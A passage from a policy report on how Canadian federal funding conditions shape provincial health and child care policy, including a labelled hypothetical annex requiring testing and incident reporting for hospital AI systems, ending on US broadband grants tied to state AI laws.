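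Even after a yes vote, Alberta would have needed Parliament and enough other provinces to agree to change the Constitution. The Provincial Priorities Act remains in force after the no vote, so Smith's government can still block a federal agreement with Calgary or the University of Alberta, although it now has less reason to assume that most Albertans want to be free of federal terms.

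## Health transfers: penalties under the Canada Health Act and data reporting under the 2023 agreements

Ottawa attaches terms to more money in health care than in any other area. It paid the provinces and territories $52.1 billion through the Canada Health Transfer in 2024–25, according to Health Canada's *Canada Health Act Annual Report 2024-2025* (2026). The Canada Health Act of 1984 sets the terms for that transfer and provides two penalties for breaking them, one automatic and one discretionary. Ottawa has applied the automatic penalty in every fiscal year since 1994–95 but has never applied the discretionary one. Since 2023 it has also paid for provincial health plans through bilateral agreements, which rely more on targets and published data than on penalties.

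### How the Act works

To qualify for the full transfer, a province's health insurance plan has to meet five criteria:

- **Public administration:** a public authority runs the plan without profit and opens its accounts to audit.
- **Comprehensiveness:** the plan covers all medically necessary hospital and physician services, plus dental surgery that requires a hospital.
- **Universality:** all insured residents get these services on the same terms.
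- **Portability:** residents keep their coverage when they travel or move to another province.
- **Accessibility:** residents have reasonable access to care, without charges or discrimination standing in the way.

Provinces must also acknowledge the federal contribution and give the federal health minister any information the regulations require. The only regulations in force cover charges to patients. In principle Ottawa could make others, perhaps to collect data on AI failures that affect insured care, but a province that ignored them would face only the discretionary penalty.

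The Act treats charges to patients more strictly. Suppose, with invented figures, that a provincial plan pays a surgeon $600 for a cataract operation. The surgeon bills the patient another $200, which is extra-billing, and the clinic charges a $150 facility fee, which is a user charge. Once Health Canada confirms these charges, Ottawa must cut the province's transfer by $350. This gives the province a reason to regulate the surgeon and the clinic, since it loses as much as they collected.

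A breach of the five criteria leads to a slower procedure. Under section 14, the federal minister must notify the province, investigate, report within 90 days and meet the provincial minister on request. If the province does not make a satisfactory commitment to fix the problem, the minister refers it to cabinet, which may withhold part or all of the transfer, depending on how serious it considers the breach.

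### The deductions of 1984 to 1987

Ottawa began making automatic deductions as soon as the Act took effect. Over three years it withheld $244.7 million from seven provinces, including $106.7 million from Ontario, $84.7 million from British Columbia and $29.0 million from Alberta. Provinces could get this money back if they ended the charges within the three years. All seven did, and Ottawa refunded the full amount.

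Ontario lost $53.3 million in 1985–86 and exactly a quarter of that in 1986–87, which fits its ban on extra-billing in June 1986, near the end of the fiscal year's first quarter. The province's doctors went on strike for 25 days over the ban.

Extra-billing had saved provinces money only indirectly, by easing doctors' demands for higher fees. A dollar-for-dollar deduction probably cancelled most of that saving, and provinces had little doubt that Ottawa would impose it. The refund was also a large reward for acting before the deadline, since Ontario could recover more than $100 million by passing one law. But money was probably not the only cause, because the House of Commons had passed the Act unanimously and Ontario's Liberal minority government had promised the New Democrats a ban in exchange for their support.

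### Deductions since 1994

Charges later reappeared in private clinics. In 1995 the federal minister told the provinces that the Act's definition of a hospital included such clinics. Alberta lost about $3.6 million before it banned facility fees for insured surgery in October 1996.

The size of a deduction depends on who counts the charges. Provinces normally report them, and Health Canada makes an estimate if a report is missing or incomplete. For years it estimated the charges at British Columbia's private surgical clinics, and the deduction for 2016–17 was $184,508. After a joint federal-provincial audit, the next deduction was $15.9 million, 86 times as much. The audit probably explains most of the difference, since clinics could hardly have increased their charges that much in a year.

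The latest published deductions, from March 2025, totalled $62.2 million.

| Province or territory | Deducted | Returned in the same month | Services for which patients paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quebec | $35.2 million | $21.1 million | Diagnostic scans and tests |
| British Columbia | $23.5 million | $21.0 million | Surgery and diagnostics |
| Saskatchewan | $1.07 million | Nothing | Diagnostics |
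| New Brunswick | $851,000 | $239,000 | Diagnostics and abortion |
| Alberta | $759,000 | $5.7 million | Diagnostics |
| Nova Scotia | $721,000 | $3.8 million | Diagnostics |
| Ontario | $26,240 | $29,520 | Abortion |
| Newfoundland and Labrador | $3,787 | $3,787 | Cataract care |
| Yukon | $50 | Nothing | One case of extra-billing |

Some provinces got back more than they lost because the refunds also covered earlier years. Under a 2018 policy, Ottawa returns a deduction if the province ends the charges, and whatever led to them, within two years, and it gives partial refunds for progress. Nova Scotia recovered three years of deductions by contracting with the clinic that had charged patients, so the public plan now pays for the scans.

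The March 2025 deductions equalled about 0.12% of the transfer, and Ottawa has refunded 77% of what it has deducted since 2018. Mark Holland, then health minister, wrote in the Government of Canada's *Letter to provinces and territories* (2025) that the goal "is not to levy penalties" but to secure access to care. Refunds give a province a reason to fix the problem, but they also let it allow the charges for a while, correct them later and lose very little.

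A province that prefers its own policy can keep it and accept the penalty. New Brunswick covered abortions only in hospitals, so patients at a private clinic in Fredericton paid for themselves, and the province lost about $65,000 to $140,000 a year. A federal official told the Canadian Health Coalition that New Brunswick had made clear it would not change the rule, according to the group's *“We don’t want it to catch on like wildfire,” says Health Canada*. The province changed the rule only after voters elected a new government in October 2024. Saskatchewan law lets private clinics sell scans if they also provide a comparable scan to someone in the public queue. The province has lost $2.9 million since 2023 and received no refund.

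Deductions also come years after the charges they penalize, which makes it hard to judge whether a province has improved. Those of March 2025 were for charges in 2022–23. Alberta's deduction fell from $20.5 million in March 2024 to $759,000 a year later, and Health Canada praised the province for carrying out an action plan. But Alberta adopted that plan in 2024, after patients had paid the charges behind both deductions. The drop may be due more to a change in measurement, because 2025 was the first year in which provinces could use a new Statistics Canada survey of imaging clinics for their reports.

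### Alberta's Bill 11

Alberta is now testing whether Ottawa will ever use the discretionary penalty. Bill 11, which became law on 18 December 2025, lets some doctors work in the public system while also selling operations privately. *Alberta's proposed health insurance changes (II)* (Fierlbeck, 2025) pointed out that every province except Ontario already lets doctors practise outside the public plan, but Alberta's dual system could be unique in Canada.

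The eligible operations include hip and knee replacements, cataract surgery and hernia repair (Government of Alberta, *More choice through dual practice*, 2026). Cancer and emergency care remain public, and participating doctors must work a minimum number of hours in the public system. When the law took effect on 1 September 2026, close to 400 specialists had expressed interest and the province expected the first operations later that fall (Farrell, *Nearly 400 physicians interested in joining dual practice system*, 2026).

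Alberta argues that the Act does not prohibit private practice outside the publicly insured system. On that view, a patient who pays for a hip replacement is buying an uninsured service, so the surgeon is not adding a charge on top of a public fee. Critics reply that a surgeon enrolled in the public plan would be charging an insured resident for medically necessary care, which the Act was meant to stop. The Alberta advocacy group Friends of Medicare said in *Alberta’s Bill 11 health care law violates Canada Health Act* that legal experts had found breaches of three of the Act's criteria and both of its bans on patient charges.

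The penalty depends on how Alberta's Bill 11 breaches the Canada Health Act. If the private fees are extra-billing or user charges, Ottawa must deduct the amount charged from Alberta's health transfer, though with the usual delay this would not happen until about March 2029. Alberta might accept that. If the law instead breaches the Act's criteria by making public patients wait longer, only cabinet can impose a penalty.

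The federal health minister, Marjorie Michel, seems to be treating Alberta's expansion of private health care mainly as a breach of the Canada Health Act's criteria. According to 华侨网's *聯邦衛生部長警告阿省擴大私營醫療違法* (2026), an unnamed federal source told the Toronto Star that her 24 July letter to Alberta raised comprehensiveness and accessibility, and that Ottawa might consider a discretionary penalty if talks failed. The same report said the government had been careful not to inflame relations with Alberta before the October referendum.

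Canadian Doctors for Medicare (2026) had already urged Michel in June to begin the section 14 procedure. Lorian Hardcastle, a health law professor at the University of Calgary, was more cautious, saying that Ottawa could withhold money if it found a violation but would have to consider the political climate and the effect on patients (Zhao, 2026, *Federal health minister voices concern as Alberta implements dual-practice health-care model*).

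Cabinet would also have to choose an amount. Ottawa divides the transfer by population and Alberta has about 12% of Canada's people, so a penalty of only 1% of its share would cost the province around $60 million a year, almost as much as all the deductions of March 2025 combined.

The referendum result removed one reason for delay, but Friends of Medicare's *A Year On, It's Beyond Time to Enforce the Canada Health Act* complained on 27 November that Ottawa still had not enforced the Act. Michel may reasonably want to see how the system works before she acts. Still, Alberta can point to other breaches that Ottawa has tolerated. Health Canada acknowledges that Quebec does not pay for its residents' visits to doctors elsewhere in Canada at the rates that the portability criterion requires, and it has responded by raising the matter and continuing to monitor it. Ottawa has not imposed a discretionary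 penalty in 42 years, so Alberta has good reason to think one is unlikely.

### The 2023 health agreements

In February 2023, with hospitals still struggling after the pandemic, Ottawa offered the provinces and territories nearly $200 billion over ten years, including about $46 billion in new money. It guaranteed 5% annual growth in the main health transfer for five years to provinces and territories that promised to improve their health data. It also set aside $25 billion for bilateral agreements on four priorities: family care, health workers and treatment backlogs, mental health and addictions, and modern information systems. Separate money supported home and long-term care.

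Each province could choose its own projects within these priorities. Newfoundland and Labrador received almost $256 million for a three-year plan, according to the Government of Canada's *Canada signs close to $256 million bilateral agreement with Newfoundland and Labrador* (2024). Health Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records list New Brunswick's agreement, which also covered care for older people, at $313.1 million. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Saskatchewan agreement to Work Together to Improve Health Care for Canadians* contains the funding agreement, followed by annexes with common principles, a plan for connecting health information systems, shared "headline" indicators and the provincial action plan.

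The common indicators include the percentage of residents who have a regular family doctor or nurse practitioner and the percentage who can see their own health records online. The Canadian Institute for Health Information (CIHI), an independent non-profit organisation that collects health data nationwide, works with governments to define the indicators and publishes the results. Its influence comes from letting voters and journalists compare provinces, since it cannot withhold money.

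Quebec was the last province to sign, in March 2024, and got different terms. It follows its own health plan and accounts for the results to its own residents. For Health Canada's latest annual report on the Act, Quebec described its insurance plan but chose not to supply the statistical tables that the other provinces and territories provided.

Prince Edward Island reported its figures, but they could not show whether the federal money had helped. Its plan started at 106 registered nurses per 10,000 residents and set the same target for March 2026. The December 2025 update, the last before the deadline, gave 112.19, but the provincial government noted that this figure was for 2023, near the start of the plan. CIHI had also recently changed how it reported the measure. The province reasonably defended its modest target by saying that its population was growing rapidly, so maintaining the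 ratio required more nurses.

Gaps are easier to see under the Canada Health Act because each deduction requires a dollar amount. Health Canada estimated New Brunswick's abortion charges from 2020 to 2024 using information from the clinic and CIHI. It had to calculate Saskatchewan's diagnostic charges from information the province provided. The bilateral agreements have no comparable formula for turning a missed nursing target into a deduction.

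The first three-year agreements expired in March 2026. Ministers had set up a working group on renewal the previous October, according to the Government of Canada's *Federal, Provincial, Territorial Health Ministers’ Meeting* (2025). Ottawa also arranged at least some short-term funding. Health Canada's *Grants and Contributions* records include a $60 million agreement on the same four priorities that runs until March 2027.

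The Northwest Territories signed the first longer renewal, worth $51.2 million, on 5 October 2026. The Canadian Press' *Ottawa, Northwest Territories sign health, infrastructure funding agreement* (2026) reported that the federal government wanted seven-year deals with every province and territory, and that this one included a new four-year action plan. Michel credited the earlier agreements with improving access to hip and knee surgery.

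The $1.2 billion a year that Ottawa pays for home care, mental health and addictions services was also due to end, in March 2027, but on 14 October Ottawa extended it by one year. Manitoba's health minister, Uzoma Asagwara, said the provinces still faced "an enormous fiscal cliff" (Sanders, 2026, *Federal funding extension falls short*). The ministers then met Michel in Winnipeg, but Sanders (2026), in *Health ministers meeting ends without long-term funding commitment from Ottawa*, reported only a promise to meet again before the end of the year.

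Small provinces have particular reason to worry about losing federal health funding. In the Government of Prince Edward Island's *Statement from the Minister of Health and Wellness*, the minister estimated a shortfall of nearly $31 million a year by 2029–30 if the expiring agreements lapse. Growth in the main health transfer is also due to fall from 5% to 3% in 2028–29.

By the time an agreement expires, the province has hired staff and opened services that voters expect it to keep. Refusing the next agreement would mean cutting those staff and services or finding the money elsewhere, which gives Ottawa considerable leverage. But the same dependence makes Ottawa reluctant to withhold money during an agreement. The public dispute in October was about how much Ottawa would pay and for how long, and hardly touched on whether provinces had met their first targets. Ottawa's best chance of adding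 a new condition on AI is probably to write it into a renewal.

### Federal money for AI in health care

Federal money already helps bring AI into clinics. Canada Health Infoway, a federally funded non-profit, has offered up to 10,000 free one-year licences for AI scribes to primary care clinicians. These tools listen to an appointment and draft the clinical note. They can save a doctor hours of typing each week, but they can also leave out an allergy or add a symptom that the patient never mentioned.

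Clinicians choose from products that Infoway has already approved, so the offer includes a simple purchasing condition. This approval protects less against later errors, because a supplier may replace the underlying model during the licence term.

The AI for All strategy of June 2026 added more money. Torys' *AI for All* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes a $200 million programme for health projects, whose aims include better access to primary care, shorter emergency room waits and less paperwork for clinicians. Another $100 million would create a Health Sector Data Space with CIHI to build up and standardise data for research, and $100 million more would expand VITAL, a platform that connects clinical data from hospitals across the country.

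According to Torys, the strategy emphasises that health data must be secure, private and standardised. The firm's summary mentions no requirement to test the AI systems that use the data or to report their failures. Ottawa has also promoted safer use through guiding principles for AI in health care, which the Government of Canada's *Health agreements* page lists beside the funding agreements. These principles may help a hospital write its own policy, but a hospital does not lose a payment for ignoring them.

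Federal medical device rules cover some AI software used in health care, such as software licensed to read X-rays. They often don't cover software that writes notes or schedules appointments, even though a mistake in a note can lead to the wrong treatment.

### An illustration: an AI annex to a health agreement

Ottawa could try to fill that gap through the next round of bilateral agreements. **The annex below is an illustration. No government has proposed it, and all the figures are invented.** It assumes a province that receives $100 million a year under its agreement, roughly New Brunswick's scale.

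| Element | Illustrative term |
|---|---|
| Testing duty | Publicly funded hospitals may buy or renew an AI system that affects diagnosis, treatment, triage or clinical notes only if an outside evaluator has tested it for that use. The evaluator repeats the key tests when the supplier changes the model. |
| Reporting duty | Hospitals report a death, a serious injury or a failure that could easily have caused one within 72 hours, and send a full account within 30 days. |
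| Evidence | The province publishes a list of the AI systems in its hospitals, with test summaries, and sends incident data to CIHI in a common format. |
| Checking | The provincial auditor general examines a sample of hospitals each year. CIHI publishes the results but does not investigate. |
| Payment | $5 million of the $100 million depends on the annex. Ottawa pays it at the end of the year, once the auditor confirms that hospitals have carried out both duties. |
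| Correction | Ottawa holds an unpaid amount for two years and releases it if the province fixes the problem. |

For an AI scribe, the evaluator might compare several hundred draft notes with recordings of the appointments and count the omissions and invented details. The sample would need to include French speakers, people with strong accents and appointments where several people talk at once. Tests Health Canada had already reviewed would not have to be repeated for a licensed medical device, and one incident report would satisfy both sets of rules.

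Suppose testing costs the province $2 million a year, reporting costs $1 million, and the provincial cabinet values its freedom to make its own rules at another $1 million. Compliance costs $4 million, so the province gains by accepting $5 million to comply. If Ottawa paid in advance, the province would keep complying only if it thought the chance of losing the money if it stopped was above 80%. Paying at the end of the year avoids most of this problem, since the province has to do the work first.

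The sum is small because Ottawa could plausibly hold back $5 million without forcing a hospital ward to close, whereas a threat to hold back the whole $100 million would be hard to believe. Exact deadlines matter too, because the Supreme Court accepted substantial compliance with looser federal terms in *Finlay*.

Hospitals might still underreport, and their paperwork could look in order even if staff recorded only 10 of 50 serious incidents. An auditor would have to compare the reports with patient complaints, corrected records and messages to suppliers. British Columbia's clinic charges show how much an audit can uncover. The payment also should not depend on a low number of incidents, because that would reward hospitals for not reporting them.

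The province would sign the annex, but hospital managers would have to carry it out, so the province would need to put the same duties into its funding arrangements with hospitals, much as Ontario had to restrain its doctors in 1986. The annex would affect suppliers through their customers, and suppliers might agree to testing to keep that business. Most family doctors would fall outside the annex because they run their own practices and buy their own software. Terms on the Infoway licences would be a better way to reach them.

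A province would probably object first that Ottawa has no authority to tell hospitals what to buy. Alberta's hospital minister, Adriana LaGrange, made the same argument about Bill 11, saying that health care delivery was outside federal jurisdiction. The courts would probably allow an annex limited to publicly funded hospitals, but it could still be unpopular.

The practical objections are more serious. A rural hospital could wait months for a useful tool while an evaluator worked through a backlog, and a small supplier might decide that selling to the province was not worth the expense. Ottawa could reduce the delay by accepting test results from any province and allowing supervised trials in the meantime. The complaint that federal money is temporary would be harder to answer, because a province that built a testing office would have good reason to insist that the duties end when the payments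 stop.

Quebec would almost certainly ask to use its own evaluator and report to its own public. Ottawa could accept that with little loss of safety if Quebec still shared the details of serious incidents promptly. Prompt sharing would matter because a faulty update to an AI scribe used in Montreal might reach hospitals in Moncton the same day.

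## The child care agreements: how detailed terms changed provincial policy

The 2023 health agreements let each province choose many of its own projects and targets. The Canada-wide child care agreements, which Ottawa began signing in July 2021, were much more specific. Ottawa wanted 250,000 new child care spaces and an average parent fee of $10 a day for licensed care of young children by March 2026. Parliament could hardly have ordered the provinces to deliver either, because the provinces license and regulate child care.

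The Auditor General of Canada's *Canada-Wide Early Learning and Child Care System* (2025) puts the federal commitment at $35 billion over five years. About $27.2 billion of this was for the new agreements with provinces and territories. Most of the money outside the Canada-wide system was for Indigenous families.

These agreements were part of a wider change in federal practice. In *The Federal Spending Power in the Trudeau Era*, Graefe and Fiorillo (2023) compared five recent funding initiatives with those of 1995 to 2005, when Ottawa relied more on provinces reporting to their own voters. They found the newer agreements were more directive and required much more detailed plans and reports, including reports to Ottawa.

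### What Alberta signed

Alberta signed its agreement in November 2021, and the Government of Canada has published the text. In the opening objectives, Alberta promised to use federal money to halve average child care fees from their 2019 level by the end of 2022 and to reduce them to $10 a day by the 2025–26 fiscal year. It also promised that the share of child care workers who were fully certified would rise by at least 15 percentage points and reach at least 60%.

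The most complex terms concern for-profit centres. Ottawa wanted most of the growth in non-profit care, but Alberta already relied heavily on for-profit operators. Their agreement reserved 42,500 new spaces for non-profit, public and home-based care, and at first allowed federal money for only about 2,500 new for-profit spaces. Before for-profit care could grow further, the two governments had to agree on an expansion plan and a cost control framework to keep operators' earnings reasonable.

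Ottawa set aside about $3.8 billion for Alberta over the five years and planned to pay it in two instalments a year. The total combined a flat $2 million a year with an amount based on Alberta's share of Canada's children aged 12 or under. Alberta could not earn more by creating extra spaces, but it could lose money in several ways.

| What went wrong | What Ottawa could do |
|---|---|
| The governments had not agreed on an action plan for 2023–26 | Withhold the first 2023–24 instalment |
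| The annual report or audited accounts were missing | Withhold the year's second instalment until they arrived |
| The governments had not agreed on the for-profit plan | Hold back $44.9 million, $55.1 million and $59.2 million in successive years |
| Alberta left too much money unspent | Demand the excess within 60 days, or deduct it from later payments |
| Alberta did not meet the objectives | Withhold an unspecified amount |
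| Alberta broke the terms | End the agreement with six months' notice |

The reporting terms were strong. Alberta had to submit its annual report and accounts by 1 October, about six weeks before the November instalment. In 2025–26 that instalment was around $543 million, far more than the documents could have cost to prepare.

The clause on results was much vaguer. It said Canada "shall withhold amounts payable" if Alberta could not meet the objectives, but gave no formula and did not specify how close Alberta had to come. Alberta still charged parents $15 a day at the March 2026 deadline. By then Ottawa had extended the agreement by a year.

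The for-profit holdback was more precise. It was about 6% of Alberta's money over three years, close to the 5% in the invented AI annex, and Ottawa would release it once the two governments agreed on a plan or another use for the money. After they agreed on a plan, Alberta could fund 26,200 new for-profit spaces, more than ten times the initial allowance, according to the Government of Alberta's *Federal-provincial childcare agreement*. The holdback gave Alberta a reason to finish the plan, but Ottawa also conceded a large increase in for-profit spaces.

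Alberta's action plan had to include targets for nine indicators, among them the number of spaces, the average fee and educators' wages. Other information was close to optional, since Alberta would only "investigate" whether it could count the disabled and Indigenous children in care, and would report on unmet demand if it had the data. The short audit clause required Alberta to ensure that its spending figures were complete and accurate under its own accounting practices, but did not give federal auditors a right to inspect centres.

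Limits on unspent money became stricter each year. Alberta could ask to carry over up to 70% of its 2021–22 payment, 35% of the next year's and 10% after that. It expected $774 million in 2023–24, so the limit that year was about $77 million. If it had left $100 million unspent, it would have had to return roughly $23 million. Alberta also promised not to use the federal money to replace provincial spending already in place by March 2021.

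If either government thought the other had broken the agreement, the dispute would go first to officials, then to deputy ministers, then to ministers. The agreement did not provide for an arbitrator, so if the ministers failed, the remaining step was to end the agreement, which would have raised fees for thousands of families unless Alberta replaced the money. Every federal payment also depended on Parliament approving the funds each year, so the agreement offered little protection against the kind of cut British Columbia had challenged in 1991.

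### Fees, spaces and staff

Child care fees fell quickly. Quebec and Yukon already charged less than $10 a day, and every other province and territory reported halving its average fee by December 2022. The Auditor General of Canada estimated that the national average fee was about $16.50 a day by March 2024. By then, five provinces and all three territories had fees of $10 a day or less.

No other provinces have reached $10 a day since. paNOW's *Ottawa adding $5.4B for child care* (2026) reported in June 2026 that five provinces still had higher fees. These appear to be the five that the Auditor General of Ontario's *Canada-wide Early Learning and Child Care Program* (2025) had listed as expecting to reach $10 by March.

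| Province or territory | Average daily fee in 2026 | End of current agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Quebec, Yukon | $10 or less, as before the agreements | March 2031 |
| Manitoba, Newfoundland and Labrador, Nunavut, Saskatchewan | $10 or less, since 2023 | March 2031 |
| Northwest Territories, Prince Edward Island | $10 or less, since 2024 | March 2031 |
| British Columbia, New Brunswick, Nova Scotia | Above $10 | March 2031 |
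| Ontario | $19, with a maximum of $22 | 2031 |
| Alberta | $15 | March 2027 |

Progress on spaces was slower. Provinces and territories had created 112,165 by March 2024 and about 173,500 by June 2026, or 69% of the target. Alberta had opened 54,176 of its planned 68,700 spaces by February 2026. It had reached its original limit on for-profit spaces the previous fall, but had opened only 65% of its planned non-profit and home-based spaces. Limiting the for-profit spaces Alberta could fund could not create the non-profit operators needed to open the others.

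Part of the gap comes from how provinces spent the money. According to the federal audit, governments outside Quebec spent $6.44 billion over three years on lowering fees, $927 million on new spaces and $1.05 billion on quality, which includes wages and training. A government can lower fees as soon as it has the money to compensate operators, but it may wait years for the building and trained staff that a new centre needs.

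Lower fees also increased demand, which made care harder to find. In Statistics Canada surveys cited in the federal audit, the number of children whose parents could not find care in their community rose from 118,210 in 2020 to 156,500 in 2023. The pandemic complicates that comparison, but Ontario's records suggest a similar problem. One region's waiting list grew from about 5,000 children in December 2021 to 12,500 three years later.

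Ontario's poorer families seem to have lost some access to child care. The number of young children receiving the province's separate fee subsidy, which mostly helps low-income parents, fell by 31% between 2019 and 2023. The provincial auditor gave several reasons, including competition for spaces from families who could now afford them. Ottawa had asked provinces to give vulnerable children fair access, but the federal auditor found that Ottawa lacked the information to tell whether most provinces' plans would do so.

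Staffing results were mixed. Alberta had 32,500 early childhood educators in licensed programmes in December 2025, up 80% from 18,100 four years earlier. In Ontario, registered educators made up 58.9% of full-time programme staff when the province signed its agreement and 59.5% in December 2024, just short of the 60% target. Ontario's auditor estimated that the province could need up to 10,000 more educators by the end of 2026.

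### What the federal money caused

The federal audit says that care became cheaper "in part because of federal funding", but does not estimate how large a part. The evidence that the funding changed provincial policy is strongest for fees. Before the programme began in April 2022, Ontario operators set their own fees, and parents paid an average of about $48 a day. The province cut fees by 25% that month and by just over half at the end of the year, meeting the deadline in its agreement. Nearly every province halved fees by the same date, which seems very unlikely to have happened without the federal offer.

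The effect on spaces is harder to judge. Ontario counts its 86,000 new spaces from March 2019, three years before it signed, so the total includes some that existed before the programme. It can also count spaces at an existing centre that joined the programme late. Still, the pace rose sharply, from roughly 3,400 additional spaces a year between March 2019 and December 2022 (12,629 in total) to nearly 12,000 a year over the next two years (23,658 in total). Federal money probably explains some of the increase, but recovery from the pandemic and late enrolments would also have raised the figure.

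The number of licensed spaces also overstates the number of children in care. In December 2023, about 80,500 of the spaces in Ontario's programme, or 27%, had no child enrolled because they were vacant or not operating. The Auditor General of Canada found that the federal department had counted several hundred of one province's spaces for school-aged children, although the target was for children under six.

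Some of the federal money paid for things provinces were already doing. Alberta, for example, promised to keep using its existing wage scale for educators. The rule against replacing provincial spending helped, but it protected only spending that existed in March 2021, which leaves unknown what a province would have added later with its own money. Ontario reported spending $28.5 billion on early years and child care over the first five years, according to Employment and Social Development Canada's *Canada and Ontario agree to one-year extension* (2025), but that figure includes full-day kindergarten, which the province already had.

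The provinces also took time to use the federal money. They spent $1.57 billion of the $3.77 billion available in 2021–22, when many had only just signed and the pandemic was still closing centres. By 2023–24 they were spending nearly all of that year's funding, but they still had about $2.6 billion left over from earlier years. Ottawa recovered unspent money a few times, an average of about $1 million each time. It also delayed some payments because reports were late or incomplete.

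### Quebec's separate terms

Quebec, which had offered low-fee child care since 1997, signed what both governments called an "asymmetrical agreement", worth about $6 billion over five years. The Government of Canada's *Canada-Quebec* agreement has sections on the use of the money and on information sharing, but Quebec did not have to submit an action plan or annual reports on how it used the money. Ottawa accepted this because the province already had an affordable, well-established system.

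In practice this was close to opting out with compensation. It also meant Quebec got something for having acted first, instead of only helping to pay for cheaper care in other provinces.

The drawback was that the federal government could not tell how Quebec had used the money. The federal auditor could not break down the province's spending by purpose and took its figure for new spaces, 17,429 by March 2024, from a public dashboard. Quebec may have used the money to expand care, or the federal payment may have freed provincial money for something else. Fees were already below $10 a day, so they could not show which had happened.

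### What provinces gained by waiting

Alberta was the eighth province to sign, according to *Trudeau, Kenney ink child-care deal for Alberta* (Turnbull, 2021). New Brunswick and Ontario were still negotiating. Ottawa divided the main funding by the same formula across the country, so a province could not get a larger share by waiting. Late signers therefore had more to gain by bargaining over the terms than over their share.

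All three late provinces won permission to add some for-profit spaces, while Manitoba, Saskatchewan, Nova Scotia and Newfoundland and Labrador agreed to create only non-profit ones. British Columbia and Prince Edward Island signed earlier and also got some for-profit growth, so holding out doesn't fully explain the difference. The existing mix of operators in each province probably mattered at least as much.

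Ontario signed last, in March 2022. It had until December 2026 to create all 86,000 spaces, nine months longer than the national deadline. It also kept the first year's money, spending its five-year allocation of $10.23 billion over four years. But parents paid full fees until the programme began, and spending five years of funding in four hid the programme's annual cost. By 2025 the province expected a shortfall of about $1.95 billion for 2026–27.

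Reluctant provinces got another chance when Ottawa offered to extend the agreements to March 2031, with funding growing by 3% a year from April 2027. By December 2025, eight provinces had signed five-year extensions and two had chosen one-year extensions, according to Fletcher (2025). Saskatchewan's extension keeps fees at $10, and the Government of Saskatchewan changed how it funds centres, starting in July 2026, to fit the new terms.

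Alberta took one of the short extensions, worth $1.17 billion. Ottawa let it fund another 5,000 for-profit spaces and removed the limit on home-based ones, though Medicine Hat News reported that the overall limit of 68,700 stayed in place. Alberta had also wanted an agreement that treated for-profit and non-profit centres equally, and Global News reported that the province would keep pressing for one. As of late September 2026, Alberta was the only province without a longer deal.

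Ontario also signed for one year, and persuaded Ottawa to advance it $695 million of future funding so that it could keep fees at $19 through 2026. In June 2026, Ottawa announced $5.4 billion in new money over two years for all the provinces and territories. They could spend it flexibly but had to share more data, which Ottawa badly needed after the previous year's audit.

In September Ontario accepted another four years and $12 billion, plus its share of the new money. CP24's *Affordable child-care program extended in Ontario, but not to $10 a day* (2026) reported that the province had promised only to hold fees at their current level until 30 June 2027. Ontario had created just under 60,000 of its 86,000 spaces. Paul Calandra, the province's education minister, said Ottawa would have to provide "significantly more dollars" if it wanted lower fees.

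So the holdouts mainly gained looser conditions. The largest sum of new money went to provinces that had signed early. Ottawa could have refused Ontario's terms and let the agreement lapse, but that would have put at risk the savings of parents there, which the federal minister, Patty Hajdu, estimated at about $9,000 a year per child. A missed target gives the funder a reason to cut payments, but here a cut would have made the target harder to reach.

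### The 2024 Act

Parliament passed the Canada Early Learning and Child Care Act in March 2024. The Act states the goal of affordable, high-quality care for every family and commits the federal government to long-term funding, mainly through agreements with provinces and Indigenous peoples. It also requires the responsible minister to report on progress every year. This requirement could help, because the federal auditor found that the department was more than four years behind on its national progress reports.

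The Act does not specify an annual sum, make $10 a day a legal entitlement or allow parents to demand a space. It also has no equivalent of the Canada Health Act's dollar-for-dollar deduction, so if Ontario raised fees to $30 a day, any penalty would have to come from its agreement. A future Parliament could repeal the Act or approve less money, but repeal would require a public vote in Parliament, which makes it harder for Ottawa to abandon the programme quietly.

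### Why the terms changed provincial policy

The fee terms worked best because provinces could carry them out through the systems they already used to license centres, set staffing rules and pay subsidies. Alberta could spend up to 10% of the federal money on administration. A province asked to supervise AI in hospitals would need a similar allowance, probably a larger one at first, because it would have to hire people who could test the software.

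The terms also reached private businesses that had no agreement with Ottawa. Ontario sends the money to 47 local managers, who pay the operators. Operators can stay out of the programme, but those that join must keep to the fee limit. The Auditor General of Ontario gives the example of a centre with $100 in revenue, which receives $22 from parents and $78 from governments. Few operators could replace that public money, and in the year to December 2024 only 10 left the programme while 215 joined. A province could pass AI terms on to private clinics in the same way, since the public health plan pays for most of their work.

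Recurring payments also mattered, as they do in health care. Ottawa used the 2026 payment to ask for better data. It would have much less influence after a hospital had spent a single grant to buy software.

Fees were also easy to check. A parent billed $30 a day knows that the centre has broken a $22 limit. Patients cannot check the notes an AI scribe writes as easily.

Counting spaces created a different problem. In March 2025 Ontario lowered the targets for regions that were falling behind and raised them for regions with more capacity to build. This made the provincial total easier to reach, but new spaces would not necessarily go where families needed them most. A province paid to test 500 AI systems could likewise start with simple scheduling tools and leave the systems that help diagnose patients until last.

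More specific terms might help. One Ontario region asked a group of centres to hold 20% to 30% of their spaces for children who qualified for the low-income subsidy. Over two years, the share of children receiving the subsidy rose from 20% to 22% in those centres and fell from 23% to 14% in the others. The participating centres may have been unusually willing to help, so the comparison isn't conclusive. But it suggests Ottawa should name the AI systems it most wants hospitals to test, and pay for those tests separately.

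## United States broadband grants used against state AI laws

While Ottawa paid provinces to carry out its child care policy, President Donald Trump's administration has threatened to withhold broadband grants from US states to stop them from regulating AI. Its targets could include laws that require the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, duties that another government might want to pay for. As of early December 2026, no state is known to have lost money over an AI law, and New York and Illinois have enacted new ones since the threat.

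### The BEAD programme

The money comes from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) programme, run by the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), a Commerce Department agency. Congress created BEAD in November 2021 with $42.45 billion to bring high-speed internet to the whole country, according to NTIA's *BEAD Restructuring Policy Notice* (2025). In 2023 NTIA divided most of the money among the states, based mainly on how many homes and businesses lacked adequate service. Each state then chose internet providers to build the networks and sent its plan to NTIA for approval.

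A state may also have money left over after paying for construction. The 2021 law allows states to spend this money, which officials call "non-deployment" funds, on other uses, such as helping people afford computers or installing Wi-Fi in apartment buildings. The amount grew after June 2025, when NTIA stopped favouring fibre-optic cable and told states to look for the cheapest option. Roll Call's *NTIA opens door to new federal broadband grants* (2026) put the remainder at roughly $21 billion in September 2026, about half of the programme.

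### The 2025 Senate proposal

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. The ban had no grant attached. Senate Republicans planned to pass the bill through reconciliation, which avoids a filibuster but excludes provisions with no real effect on the federal budget. A plain ban would probably have broken that rule, so Ted Cruz of Texas, chair of the Senate commerce committee, turned it into a condition on BEAD broadband money.

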